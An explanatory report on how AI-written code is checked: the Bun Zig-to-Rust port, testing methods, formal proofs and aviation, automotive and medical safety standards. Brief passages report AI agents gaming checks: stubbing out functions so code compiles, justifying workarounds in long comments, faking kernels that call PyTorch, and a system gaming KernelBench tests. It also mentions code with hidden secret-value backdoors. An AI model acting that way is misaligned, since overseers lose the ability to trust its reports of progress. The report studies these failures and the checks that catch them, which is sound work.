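If a compiler makes no errors on 200,000 random programs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 67,000, but only for the kind of program that the generator produces. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a generator eventually stops finding bugs because of its own biases, even if the compiler still has some. After Csmith had stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods still found many. Regehr has no doubt that the AI-written compiler also contains more bugs.

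Regehr's result still counts against the most pessimistic reading of Lattner's prediction. Eleven fixes were enough to make the compiler work on the programs his tools generate. He had thought it might be too specialised for its original tests for any small set of fixes to make it work on other programs. Both tools generate only valid programs, though, so they would never expose the compiler's failure to reject invalid ones.

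### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which leaves most memory management to the programmer, and they kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5. He and Anthropic therefore both benefit if the project looks like a success.

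The translation had two references, the old code and Bun's test suite. The agents followed the old code file by file without redesigning it. The test suite is written in TypeScript and tests Bun from the outside, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 agents worked at once. Two more agents reviewed each change, with instructions to assume it was wrong. They saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning. One reviewer found code that compiled and looked plausible but released a block of memory while another library was still using it.

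#### From compiler errors to passing tests

None of the code worked when the agents finished writing it. After they resolved its circular dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents divided these by component and used them as a to-do list.

When asked to get the components to compile, some of the agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are empty stand-ins that compile but don't do the work. The stubs would have looked like progress to anyone counting only compiler errors. The agents also wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within hours.

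When everything compiled, the next goal was to run `bun --version`, which only prints the version number. First the linker failed, and then the program crashed on startup. After the agents fixed both problems, they worked through Bun's other commands and then its tests. In the first run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 were still failing. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner says nobody had skipped or deleted a test, and that he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

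Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began using the Rust version of Bun on 17 June. Sumner reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that "barely anyone noticed" otherwise. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, inspected his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun. This confirms that Anthropic shipped the new version to its customers, but not that it runs without faults.

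#### What the tests missed

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did in the Rust one. It had fixed all of them. According to Sumner, most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, like the weekday function. Here is one in simplified form:

```
assert(add_to_reload_list(file) == expected)          // Zig
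debug_assert!(add_to_reload_list(file) == expected)   // Rust
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. In Zig, the call that adds the file always runs. Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line, including the call, from the version that users get. Automatic reloading therefore worked for developers with a debug build but failed for some users.

Another fault came from a temporary value. An agent had set a block size to 64, where the Zig code used 2,048, and left a comment that a later phase would correct it. This cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which is too few for some real projects. A test project with a few hundred files would never reach that limit.

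Because of a third fault, the new version printed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. No test covered this, but running the same commands in the old and new versions and comparing their output might have caught it. Sumner doesn't describe any such comparison beyond the existing tests.

After the merge, the team began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. Fuzzing has run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Some of the bugs behind these fixes may be older than the port, since the agents copied the Zig code closely.

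Bun 1.4, the first stable release written in Rust, came out in August 2026. According to its release notes, it passes 1,517 more tests than before from the test suite of Node.js, a competing program. This is useful evidence because other people wrote those tests. The next update fixed 202 issues, but that total doesn't separate faults caused by the port to Rust from other faults.

#### Was the test suite good enough?

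Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks the tests were too weak to justify the release. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he points out that the Zig version passed the same test suite and was still full of bugs. He also disputes Sumner's statement that the team was already fuzzing the Zig version around the clock, and says the team told him it was not fuzzing anything. Kelley has an interest too, because a well-known project left his language and its developers blamed many of their bugs on manual memory management.

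Another programmer, AkitaOnRails, replied in *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026). The reply defends the port as serious engineering and lists the steps: the translation guide, the trial run, the hostile reviewers, the compiler errors, and tests on several platforms. This answers the charge of carelessness better than it answers Kelley's question, because a careful process can still rely on tests that miss problems.

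Kelley is right that passing the suite did not show that Bun was free of bugs, and the 19 regressions confirm it. But the new version only had to be at least as good as the old one. For memory errors, the Rust compiler provided evidence that didn't depend on the tests, except in the roughly 4% of the code where some of its checks are switched off. Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Together with several weeks of use in Claude Code, this is fairly good evidence that the port succeeded, although most of it comes from the company that owns Bun. It would be much weaker evidence for software that has to work correctly the first time.

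### When there is no reference

Both projects had unusually good references to check the code against. The compiler had GCC, established test suites and many existing C programs, while Bun had its old version and more than a million checks. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists two conditions for repeating the port: an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

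Paul Dix, a software developer whom Willison quotes, thinks that people who dismiss the port because it had an oracle underrate it. He believes AI can produce highly complex software if someone builds a system to verify the software and gives the AI proper direction. That may be true, but Bun already had most of its verification system when the port began, while for new software somebody has to build one.

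#### Writing a slow version first

Generated code can be checked against a second program that is too slow for real use but simple enough to trust. Suppose an assistant writes a fast route planner for a patient transport service. A simple program can try all 40,320 possible orders of eight stops and pick the shortest route. The team runs both programs on a thousand random sets of eight stops and investigates any case where the fast one returns a longer route. This doesn't test routes with 50 stops, but many faults in the method will also appear with eight.

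A person, or at least an agent that hasn't seen the fast version, should write the simple one. Separate agents can still misread an unclear specification in the same way, so somebody who knows the job should also check a few of the simple version's routes on a map.

#### Testing properties

Property-based testing checks a rule on many random inputs. Here an assistant has written a function that divides a bill into equal instalments:

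```python
def split(total_cents, n):
    return [total_cents // n] * n
```

The operator `//` divides and rounds down. A test that splits $90 into three instalments of $30 passes. The tester then states the rule that the instalments must add up to the bill. A testing library tries hundreds of random bills and soon finds one that breaks the rule. For example, splitting $483.17 into seven instalments gives payments of $69.02, which leaves 3 cents unpaid. The library then looks for the smallest failing case, such as a bill of 1 cent in two instalments, because a small example is easier to understand.

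A single rule is rarely enough. A function that puts the whole bill into the first instalment also satisfies this one, so the tester should also require that no two instalments differ by more than a cent. For the pump, a natural rule is that doubling the patient's weight must double the rate, but the function without the 60 satisfies that rule too.

The sanitizers that found faults in AI-written programs after those programs had passed their tests also check rules of this kind, such as never reading memory that doesn't belong to the program. Random inputs are still only a sample, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input.

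#### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program with one small change in each, such as a plus turned into a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests pass on a copy, they would probably also miss a real fault of that kind.

Suppose a program deletes backups that are more than 30 days old. Its tests check that it keeps a backup from 5 days ago and deletes one from 90 days ago. A mutation testing tool changes the 30 to 60, and both tests still pass. The team now knows to add tests for backups that are 30 and 31 days old.

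*TestSuiteBench* used the same idea to grade agents' tests by the planted faults they caught. But a high score doesn't mean the expected answers are right. The assistant's test for the pump function would get an excellent score, because almost any change to the faulty formula gives a result other than 0.25 and makes the test fail.

#### Running alongside people

Many new programs take over a job that people already do by hand, and those people can serve as the reference. The hospital could run the new dosing software for a month while pharmacists continue to calculate every rate themselves and no pump uses the software's output. Someone then investigates each difference between the software's rates and the pharmacists'. Some differences will probably be the pharmacists' mistakes. The trial takes staff time and a month will include few rare cases, but it tests the software on real orders before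 it can harm anyone.

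## Can a mathematical proof take the place of running the code?

A mathematical proof can establish a result for every input at once. Take a repaired version of the function that split a bill into instalments:

```python
def split(total_cents, n):
    share, extra = divmod(total_cents, n)
    return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (n - extra)
```

Python's `divmod` returns both the whole part of a division and the remainder, so total_cents = n × share + extra. The function returns `extra` instalments of share + 1 cents and n − extra instalments of share cents. Together they come to

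extra × (share + 1) + (n − extra) × share = n × share + extra = total_cents.

This holds for every bill and every number of instalments from 1 upwards, and no amount of random testing could establish that. It doesn't hold for zero instalments, where the function stops with an error.

Few programs are simple enough to prove correct by hand, and a long proof on paper can contain mistakes. Formal verification therefore uses software to prove that code meets a written specification, or to check an existing proof.

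### How the tools work

In an interactive theorem prover, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, a person or an AI states what the program must do and writes the proof step by step. After each step, the prover shows what is still unproved. It rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, however convincing it sounds, and accepts the proof only when nothing is left to prove.

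Solver-based checking needs less writing. Someone attaches a contract to a function, which states what the function may assume about its inputs and what it promises about its result. The tool turns both into a logical formula, and a solver searches for an input that breaks the promise. This Java function removes the minus sign from a number:

```java
int magnitude(int a) {      // promise: the result is never negative
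    return a < 0 ? -a : a;
}
```

The solver finds an input that fails, −2,147,483,648. Its positive version is one more than a Java `int` can hold, so the function returns the negative number unchanged. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that input. If no input failed, the solver could prove that. The solver can also run out of time, in which case the user learns nothing about the code.

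Loops are harder, because a solver can't follow a loop that might run any number of times. Usually somebody has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Bounded model checking avoids this by following each loop only up to a fixed limit. The tool replaces the loop with, say, ten copies of its contents and has the solver check the result for failures. Suppose a program copies a name into a space for 16 letters without checking its length. The tool misses the error with a limit of ten and needs a limit of at least 17, because the 17th letter is the first to land outside the space. If the tool finds no failure and can also show that the loop never runs past the limit, the result is a full proof. This is often possible in control software, where programmers tend to avoid loops without a fixed maximum.

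### Returning failed proofs to the model

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built Forge, a system that combines theorem proving, solver-based checking and a tool that explores a model of how the program behaves. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote Java controllers, 221 to 618 lines long, for three machines from published studies: a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. From each program, Forge extracts a model of the machine's modes, such as "moving" and "turning", and the rules for switching between them. Dafny, a language with a built-in solver, checks the contract of each switch. FDR4 searches the whole model for situations where the controller gets stuck or repeats internal steps forever. Isabelle, the theorem prover, proves that every mode has a next step and that certain conditions always hold. When a check fails, Forge traces the failure to lines of Java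 and gives Claude instructions for changing them.

Wei and colleagues compared three conditions:

| What the model got back | Runs | Fully verified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single attempt) | 30 | 0 |
| Errors from compiling the code and extracting the model | 15 | 0 |
| Those errors and the verifiers' failures | 15 | 15 |

The successful runs took two or three rounds each, with at most about 15 minutes of checking per run. The single attempts are a weak comparison, because 11 of the 30 programs didn't compile and the model had no chance to repair them. In the middle condition, the model could repair compile errors, but every program still failed at least one verifier, which is good evidence that the verifiers' messages help a model satisfy the verifiers.

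Passing verification is limited evidence that the controllers became safer, because some of the corrections made the code easier to verify without making it behave better. All ten single attempts at the ground robot contained a clash with a reserved word, which is a problem for the tools but probably not for the robot. In another case, Isabelle rejected the leak detector because its final mode had no next step, although Wei and colleagues describe this as harmless in the Java program.

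Forge also derives its contracts and models from the Java code. If that code made the robot turn 10 cm from a wall when the requirements specified 50 cm, the contract would probably contain the 10 cm figure too. Forge checks that each requirement has some code attached, but this can only reveal missing code.

### A processor in Rocq

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had agents write a program and its specification in the same prover. The program was an interpreter for RISC-V, an open processor design, and had to handle 47 instructions. Such an interpreter lets a computer run programs written for a different processor.

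One instruction jumps to a new memory address, which must always be even. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the instruction as a function in Rocq and stated this requirement. Their proof replaces the function's name with its definition, which ends by clearing the last binary digit of the address. An earlier proof shows that this always leaves an even number. The agents also proved requirements that apply to all the instructions. For example, none can change register 0, a storage place that must always hold zero.

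The agents finished in 30 minutes without human help, writing 821 lines of functions and 922 lines of specifications and proofs. Another tool translated the functions into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agents added 88 lines of input and output code, which Rocq had not checked. When Fang and Xiong ran the program, it passed all 265 tests, and 12 hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs produced no crashes or hangs.

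Fang and Xiong argue that an implementation that violates its specification cannot pass verification. This is true if the checker is sound, but the model wrote the specification and the tests as well as the code. If it misread the processor manual, it could put the same mistake in all three. The fuzzing would not reveal the mistake either, because it checked only for crashes and hangs. A better check would be to run the same programs on an established RISC-V simulator and compare the results, which Fang and Xiong don't report doing.

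Another agent attempted the same task using Dafny instead of Rocq. It wrote 2,070 lines in 30 minutes but did not complete the verification. Dafny's solver kept timing out without indicating why, so the agent tried one variation after another. Rocq displayed exactly what remained to be proved, so the agent using it could work on that directly. This was only one run with each tool, and Dafny's messages were useful enough in Forge, so the comparison doesn't settle which tool is better for AI.

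### When the solver reaches no verdict

A solver can also fail on code that may be good. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) covers two modules from Scania trucks. One warns the driver when the steering fluid is low, and the other blocks the gearbox when the engine could run too fast. For the versions that Scania's engineers wrote, the tool proved everything in the contracts in less than 15 seconds.

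Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o then wrote their own versions. All three gearbox modules in the reported results passed the proof. All three fluid modules compiled, but the tool hit its ten-minute limit without completing the proof.

Amilon and colleagues stress that a failed verification doesn't show that the code is wrong. For instance, the model has to supply a contract for every helper function, so correct code with a missing contract would fail. Two of the fluid modules were about twice as long as the engineers' 88 lines, but the third had 83, so length can't be the whole explanation. These preliminary trials did not include a correction loop like Forge's. A team that can't verify its code has to rewrite it until the tool can verify it, or find other evidence that it works.

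### An empty list is in order

Suppose somebody asks an assistant for a function that sorts a list, and specifies that no item in the output may be smaller than the one before it. This function meets the specification:

```python
def sort(items):
    return []
```

A sorting function that always returns an empty list can be proved to return sorted output, because an empty list has no items out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules this function out, but a list of zeros still passes. Also requiring every input item to appear in the output isn't enough, because a function could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The specification has to say that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For a list of numbers, this leaves only one right answer. For a list of patients sorted by urgency, it leaves open the order of equally urgent patients,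 and the clinic may want them in order of arrival.

No programmer would write this function by accident, but an AI that keeps trying until the checker accepts its code could end up with something similar. A team can test the specification by writing a few deliberately wrong programs like this one and seeing whether the checker accepts any of them.

Specifications that require nothing turn up in practice. The first version of Forge had Dafny and Isabelle prove conditions that consisted only of the word "true", so every program passed. Wei and colleagues replaced these conditions and added an audit that flags any new ones.

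#### Safe rules that get stuck

A specification can also be sensible but incomplete. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, write rules for a simulated steel mill, which thins a hot slab by rolling it several times. Before each pass, a rule sets how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The solver Z3 proved that none of the 174 rules checked ever makes the slab thinner than the target, exceeds the mill's limit on reduction per pass, or sets a negative reduction. For most of the eight other requirements, Z3 couldn't analyze the code of many rules, so the team ran each rule on 207 inputs instead.

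The rule with the highest score passed this audit without an error, but it could still get stuck. In one job with a target of 2 mm, the slab had reached 5.400015 mm and the simulator allowed a reduction of up to 3.4 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was 0.000015 mm too much for one pass, so the rule skipped its finishing step and output a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab stayed as it was, and the rule repeated the same output until it ran out of passes.

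This happened in five of 42 jobs that were unlike those used in the search. The rule never broke a safety limit, because it never took off too much. The fault would have been exposed if someone had written down one more requirement, that the rule take off at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows it.

The proved limits also didn't cover the load on the machinery. The best rule exceeded force or torque (twisting force) limits 13 times in 81 test jobs, compared with four times for a simple human-written rule.

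The proofs succeeded for all 174 rules because they depend more on the simulator than on the rules. Before each pass, the simulator lists the reductions it will allow, and it then enforces that list. Z3 showed that everything on the list respects the three limits. The result therefore can't distinguish a good rule from a bad one, but the design is useful for safety-relevant code. Proving that a small piece of code blocks dangerous commands is often much easier than proving anything about the large generated program that issues them. For example, a few lines of code in the drug pump could block any rate above a fixed maximum. They would protect the patient from a large overdose, but not from a rate that is 60 times too low.

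### What lies outside the proof

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, used AI agents to write programs for graphics chips, called kernels, and prove them correct. They covered all 100 tasks in the first level of KernelBench, the benchmark on which Sakana's system gamed its tests. One of these tasks, softmax, turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The benchmark's lists have 393,216 numbers, so no share is larger than about 0.000007, and the test tolerates errors of 0.0001. A kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes the test, even in the repaired version of the benchmark, but it would be impossible to prove that its output matches the softmax formula.

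But most of these proofs leave out rounding. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation. The proofs for 86 of the tasks ignore this rounding and put no limit on the error, while those for the other 14 cover the exact output. On one task, a simple kernel added about a million products in order, and its result differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5. A version that tracked the rounding error reduced the difference to about 0.03. Both versions satisfy the same specification, so somebody had to run them to find out that one was much less accurate.

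The program that runs can differ in similar ways from the one that was proved correct. Whole numbers in Rocq have no size limit, but the C++ version of the RISC-V interpreter stores them in 64 bits, so the proofs carry over only if no intermediate calculation needs more. Fang and Xiong assume that the translation tool preserves the program's behaviour. Wei and colleagues likewise have no proof that the model Forge extracts means the same as the Java code, and they advise engineers not to trust Forge's evidence without reviewing it.

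A proof usually doesn't cover hardware or timing either. Scania's scheduler runs each module every 10 milliseconds. A proof that the fluid module calculates the right warning doesn't show that the module finishes in time, or that the fluid sensor still works. The proof also assumes that the functions the module calls elsewhere in the truck's software satisfy their contracts, and it no longer applies if one of them doesn't. A module can also satisfy its own contract and still call a function it shouldn't call. Amilon and colleagues built a separate tool to check that each module calls only the functions on an approved list.

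#### Faults in the checker

The program that checks the proof can be wrong too. When the tool that Siboni and colleagues used to translate Python into logic couldn't follow an instruction that changed a variable, it kept using the old value. It therefore "proved" for 63 rules that a thicker slab always gets at least as large a reduction. The best rule was one of the 63, but with a target of 5 mm it can give a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm and only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. After the team corrected the tool, it could not prove this requirement for any rule. The faulty tool had also "proved" another requirement for all 174 rules, because it had compared a formula with itself. The corrected version proved that requirement for 98.

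The team found these faults when they ran the tool on all 174 rules. Siboni and colleagues had written the translator themselves, and established provers have been used and scrutinized far more. Even so, Martínez and Sorensen note that solvers and proof checkers have contained faults that let false claims through. They consider this risk acceptable because everyone shares the same few checkers, so a repair helps every program, whereas each new benchmark needs its own tests and tolerances.

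### Cheap proofs, expensive specifications

Proofs used to take too much work for ordinary software. Fang and Xiong point out that landmark projects such as the verified C compiler CompCert each took person-years of manual proof. Their own, much smaller project took half an hour. AI is also unusually well suited to writing proofs, because the prover checks every step automatically and nobody has to trust the result. With generated tests, a reviewer has to judge whether each expected answer is right. The work also gets easier as proved parts accumulate. After the agents had proved one of the KernelBench functions that measure a model's error, Martínez and Sorensen needed only about 60 lines for each of three similar ones.

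A proof can also rule out faults that someone has hidden on purpose. Generated code might behave correctly except when it receives one secret value, which tests would almost certainly not include. A proof that the output is right for every input covers that value too.

The main counterargument is that somebody still has to decide what to prove. For the steering-fluid module, Amilon and colleagues wrote 271 lines of contracts for 88 lines of C. Specifying and verifying each module took about two person-weeks, although the proof itself ran in seconds. The requirements documents were poor, and the researchers had to consult the engineers' code to find out what some requirements meant, but new software has no such code.

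Martínez and Sorensen reply that a specification is shorter than the code, easier to read and reusable. This is true of their kernels, because mathematics already defines matrix multiplication, and one definition serves every program that does it. It wasn't true of the fluid module. Even with the kernels, a person reviewed the agents' work. The agents had at first produced fake solutions that just called PyTorch, and the proof language has a command, `admit()`, that accepts any claim without proof. The agents may use `admit()` in drafts, and a scan checks that none remain at the end.

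Some requirements, such as the memory rules that sanitizers check, are the same for every program, so no one has to work out what a particular program is for. An earlier system, ProofWright, proved this kind of safety for 74% of the same 100 tasks but proved that the kernel computes the right function for only 14%, according to Martínez and Sorensen. Proofs against crashes and memory faults will therefore probably become easy to get well before proofs that a dose is right.

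If an assistant leaves the 60 out of the pump function, it can also leave it out of the specification, and the prover will accept the result. But a formula in a specification, like code, can be worked out for a real patient and the answer compared with the pharmacists' table.

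## What has to be shown before generated code controls a car, an aircraft or a medical device?

Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices need evidence that their software is safe before they sell it, and safety standards set out what that evidence should be. The main standards are older than AI assistants, and most of their demands apply to a piece of code no matter who or what wrote it. All of them demand more when a failure could do more harm:

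| Standard | Field | Levels, mildest to strictest | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft | E to A | How badly a failure could affect the aircraft and the people in it |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | QM, then ASIL A to D | Severity, how often the situation arises, and whether people can still avoid harm |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial systems | SIL 1 to 4 | How much the safety function has to reduce the risk |
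| IEC 62304 | Medical software | A to C | How serious an injury the software could contribute to |

The letters run in opposite directions, so level A is the strictest in aviation and class A is the least strict in medicine. The drug pump would be in class C, because delivering a drug at the wrong rate could kill a patient.

For cars, engineers score each possible failure for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, where 3 means people can hardly avoid the harm). If no score is zero, the sum determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL): 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management (QM). Software that slams on the brakes on a motorway scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If the same fault could occur only while the car is being towed by another car, the exposure might be 1, which would reduce the sum to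 7 and the level to ASIL A.

In the US, manufacturers may use DO-178C or another method to show that flight software complies with the regulations. If they use DO-178C, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) tells them to satisfy every objective for their software's level, with 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Among the demands behind these objectives, traceability and independence are particularly relevant to generated code.

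Traceability means that every requirement is linked to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and that all code is linked to a requirement. For example, the pump might be required to stop its motor within a second of detecting an air bubble. For cars, *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes a chain of links from hazard analysis to test evidence for particular clauses of ISO 26262. It proposes that language models draft these links, but only with a structured database behind them, because invented links would be unacceptable in a safety case. A generated link can look convincing and still be wrong. A test called `test_air_bubble` might be linked to the pump's requirement but check only that the alarm lamp lights up, not that the motor stops.

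Independence means somebody other than the developer does the checking. DO-178C requires it for 30 objectives at level A but only two at level D. An engineer who prompts an assistant and accepts its code is arguably the developer, so a colleague should review the code. DO-178C also allows a tool to do the equivalent of a human check, but a second AI agent used this way must satisfy the rules for tools.

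### Does the team have to qualify the assistant?

Qualifying a tool means showing, with documents and tests, that it does what the team relies on it to do. Under DO-178C, a team must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required step if the team doesn't verify the tool's output. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives much the same rule. A team may therefore use an unqualified assistant to write flight software if the code goes through every check that handwritten code would get.

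The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, takes the same view of AI tools. In a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) writes that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA says they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is guidance, not a binding rule, and the word "may" leaves room for exceptions.

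Aviation has long treated compilers this way. A compiler can introduce errors, but teams seldom qualify one, because they test the compiled program.

#### What qualification would take

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, describes how to qualify a tool. It has five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains the three criteria that decide the level, and Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists the results:

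| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team has also dropped or reduced another check because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error in the item it checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An assistant that writes code belongs in the first row. According to Pothon, even TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does and a check that the tool complies with it. It is hard to see how anyone could write such a description for a language model, which will respond to almost any request and may respond differently when given the same request again. Qualifying a current model at TQL-1, to write level A code, is therefore not realistic.

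The qualification would also be hard to keep. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the tool's version, operating environment and requirements are unchanged. If the tool changes, the team has to analyse what the change affects and requalify that part. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a bounded model checker, calls the conflict with rapid development "acute" even for this conventional tool. Companies that sell AI assistants often replace the underlying model. A team could avoid this by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model, but would still have to describe everything the model does.

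#### Tests and reviews are outputs too

If engineers check every line of an agent's code but let the agent write tests that nobody reads, the team is relying on a tool's output without verifying it, and the third row applies. If the team also stops reviewing the code because the tests pass, the second row may apply. Pothon explains that DO-178C deliberately puts several filters one after another, so that a later one can catch what an earlier one misses. A tool that replaces a filter needs stronger evidence. The code, the tests, the review comments and the trace links each need their own check.

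TQL-5 is the easiest level for an AI tool to reach because it deals mostly with what the user needs from the tool rather than how the tool works inside. But the tool still has to behave predictably. Slides from a June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, describe AI results as always approximate and leave open whether anyone can estimate how many false alarms and missed errors to expect. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

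#### Cars, factories and medical devices

ISO 26262 leads to a similar result. The team first assesses whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the safety-related product or fail to detect one. If so, the team rates its confidence that it would prevent or catch that error. If confidence is high, the tool falls into the lowest of three classes, TCL1, and needs no qualification. Otherwise, the team has to qualify the tool, for instance by testing it or by showing that its makers followed a safety standard.

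An assistant that writes code can introduce errors, so its class depends on how confident the team can be that those errors will be prevented or caught. Review by an engineer is a weak argument for high confidence, because reviewers often miss faults in tidy code. A stronger argument lists the likely errors and a check for each. For example, the team might compare results with independently calculated values to catch wrong units, and use static analysis to catch memory errors.

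IEC 61508 puts tools that contribute to the running program in its strictest class, T3. The team needs evidence that such a tool conforms to its specification or, if that evidence is unavailable, effective measures against the faults the tool could cause. IEC 62304 has no comparable scheme, but for class B and C software the manufacturer must control any tools and settings that could affect the product. ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI, may be the first standard with specific rules for AI tools. The draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying them, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion* (2026).

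#### How much time verification leaves to save

In many safety projects, writing code is a small part of the work. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes 60% to 70% of the cost and time of developing a chip. Suppose that writing code takes 20% of a project's effort and an assistant halves that, saving 10% of the total. If verification takes 60% and reviewers need a sixth longer because none of their colleagues can explain the code, the extra review adds 10% and cancels the saving.

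A team under time pressure will be tempted to treat a quick look as full verification. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) write that engineering teams can over-rely on language models or reject them without good reason. The paper sorts uses by how independently the model works, what impact it has, and how well people can observe what it produces. By these measures, a draft test plan that an engineer reads line by line carries much less risk than a change to 200 files.

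An assistant can also generate a model that is easier to check than C, such as a diagram in the engineering program Simulink. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) distinguishes this indirect route from generating code directly from text. Engineers can simulate the diagram before a conventional code generator turns it into C. The team still has to verify the diagram, but it can qualify the generator, because the same diagram always gives the same code. DO-330 includes guidance on which later checks a qualified generator can replace.

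#### AI that writes the code and AI that flies

Most of the recent guidance from aviation regulators and standards bodies concerns AI that runs inside the product. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of its next concept paper on AI, which covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. The standards body EUROCAE plans to publish ED-324, which covers aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, at the end of 2026 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

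These documents are needed for systems such as a neural network that recognises runways, because its behaviour in flight depends on its training data. When a language model writes a braking function, only the finished code runs on the aircraft, and the existing DO-178C standard can deal with that code. One principle from the FAA's roadmap for AI safety still applies, which is to treat AI as a tool rather than a human and make clear who is responsible. A manufacturer can't pass responsibility for a faulty function to the assistant.

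### Testing every condition

For level A software, DO-178C requires tests that achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which ISO 26262 highly recommends for ASIL D. A decision is a true-or-false expression, such as the one after `if`, and its conditions are its simplest parts. According to UT Dallas teaching slides, the tests must use every entry and exit point in the program, and make every decision and every condition true at least once and false at least once. They must also show that each condition can change its decision's result while the others stay the same.

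Suppose the drug pump should sound an alarm if it is running and either there is air in the tube or its door is open:

```c
if (running && (air || door_open)) sound_alarm();
```

This has the form A and (B or C). Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: running | B: air | C: door open | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
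| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

Only A differs between the first two tests, and the alarm changes, so A alone can affect the result. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. Trying every combination would take eight tests. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations but needs as few as 11 tests for MC/DC. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives a five-step method for evaluating a claim of MC/DC without a coverage tool.

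The four tests catch many likely mistakes. If an assistant wrote "and" instead of "or" between the last two conditions, the pump would stay silent in TTF. If it forgot the door, TFT would fail. But this version passes all four:

```c
if (running && (air != door_open)) sound_alarm();
```

It sounds the alarm if there is air in the tube or the door is open, but not if both are true. Only the combination TTT reveals the fault, and MC/DC doesn't require that test.

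#### Why full coverage misses a missing requirement

If the alarm should also sound when the tube is blocked, but the code never checks for this, the same four tests still give full coverage, because coverage counts only the conditions in the code. If the requirement is written down, traceability will show that no code or test is linked to it. If nobody wrote it down, coverage, traceability and mathematical proof will all miss the omission. Zheng and colleagues likewise say that no single coverage measure can establish that verification of a chip is complete.

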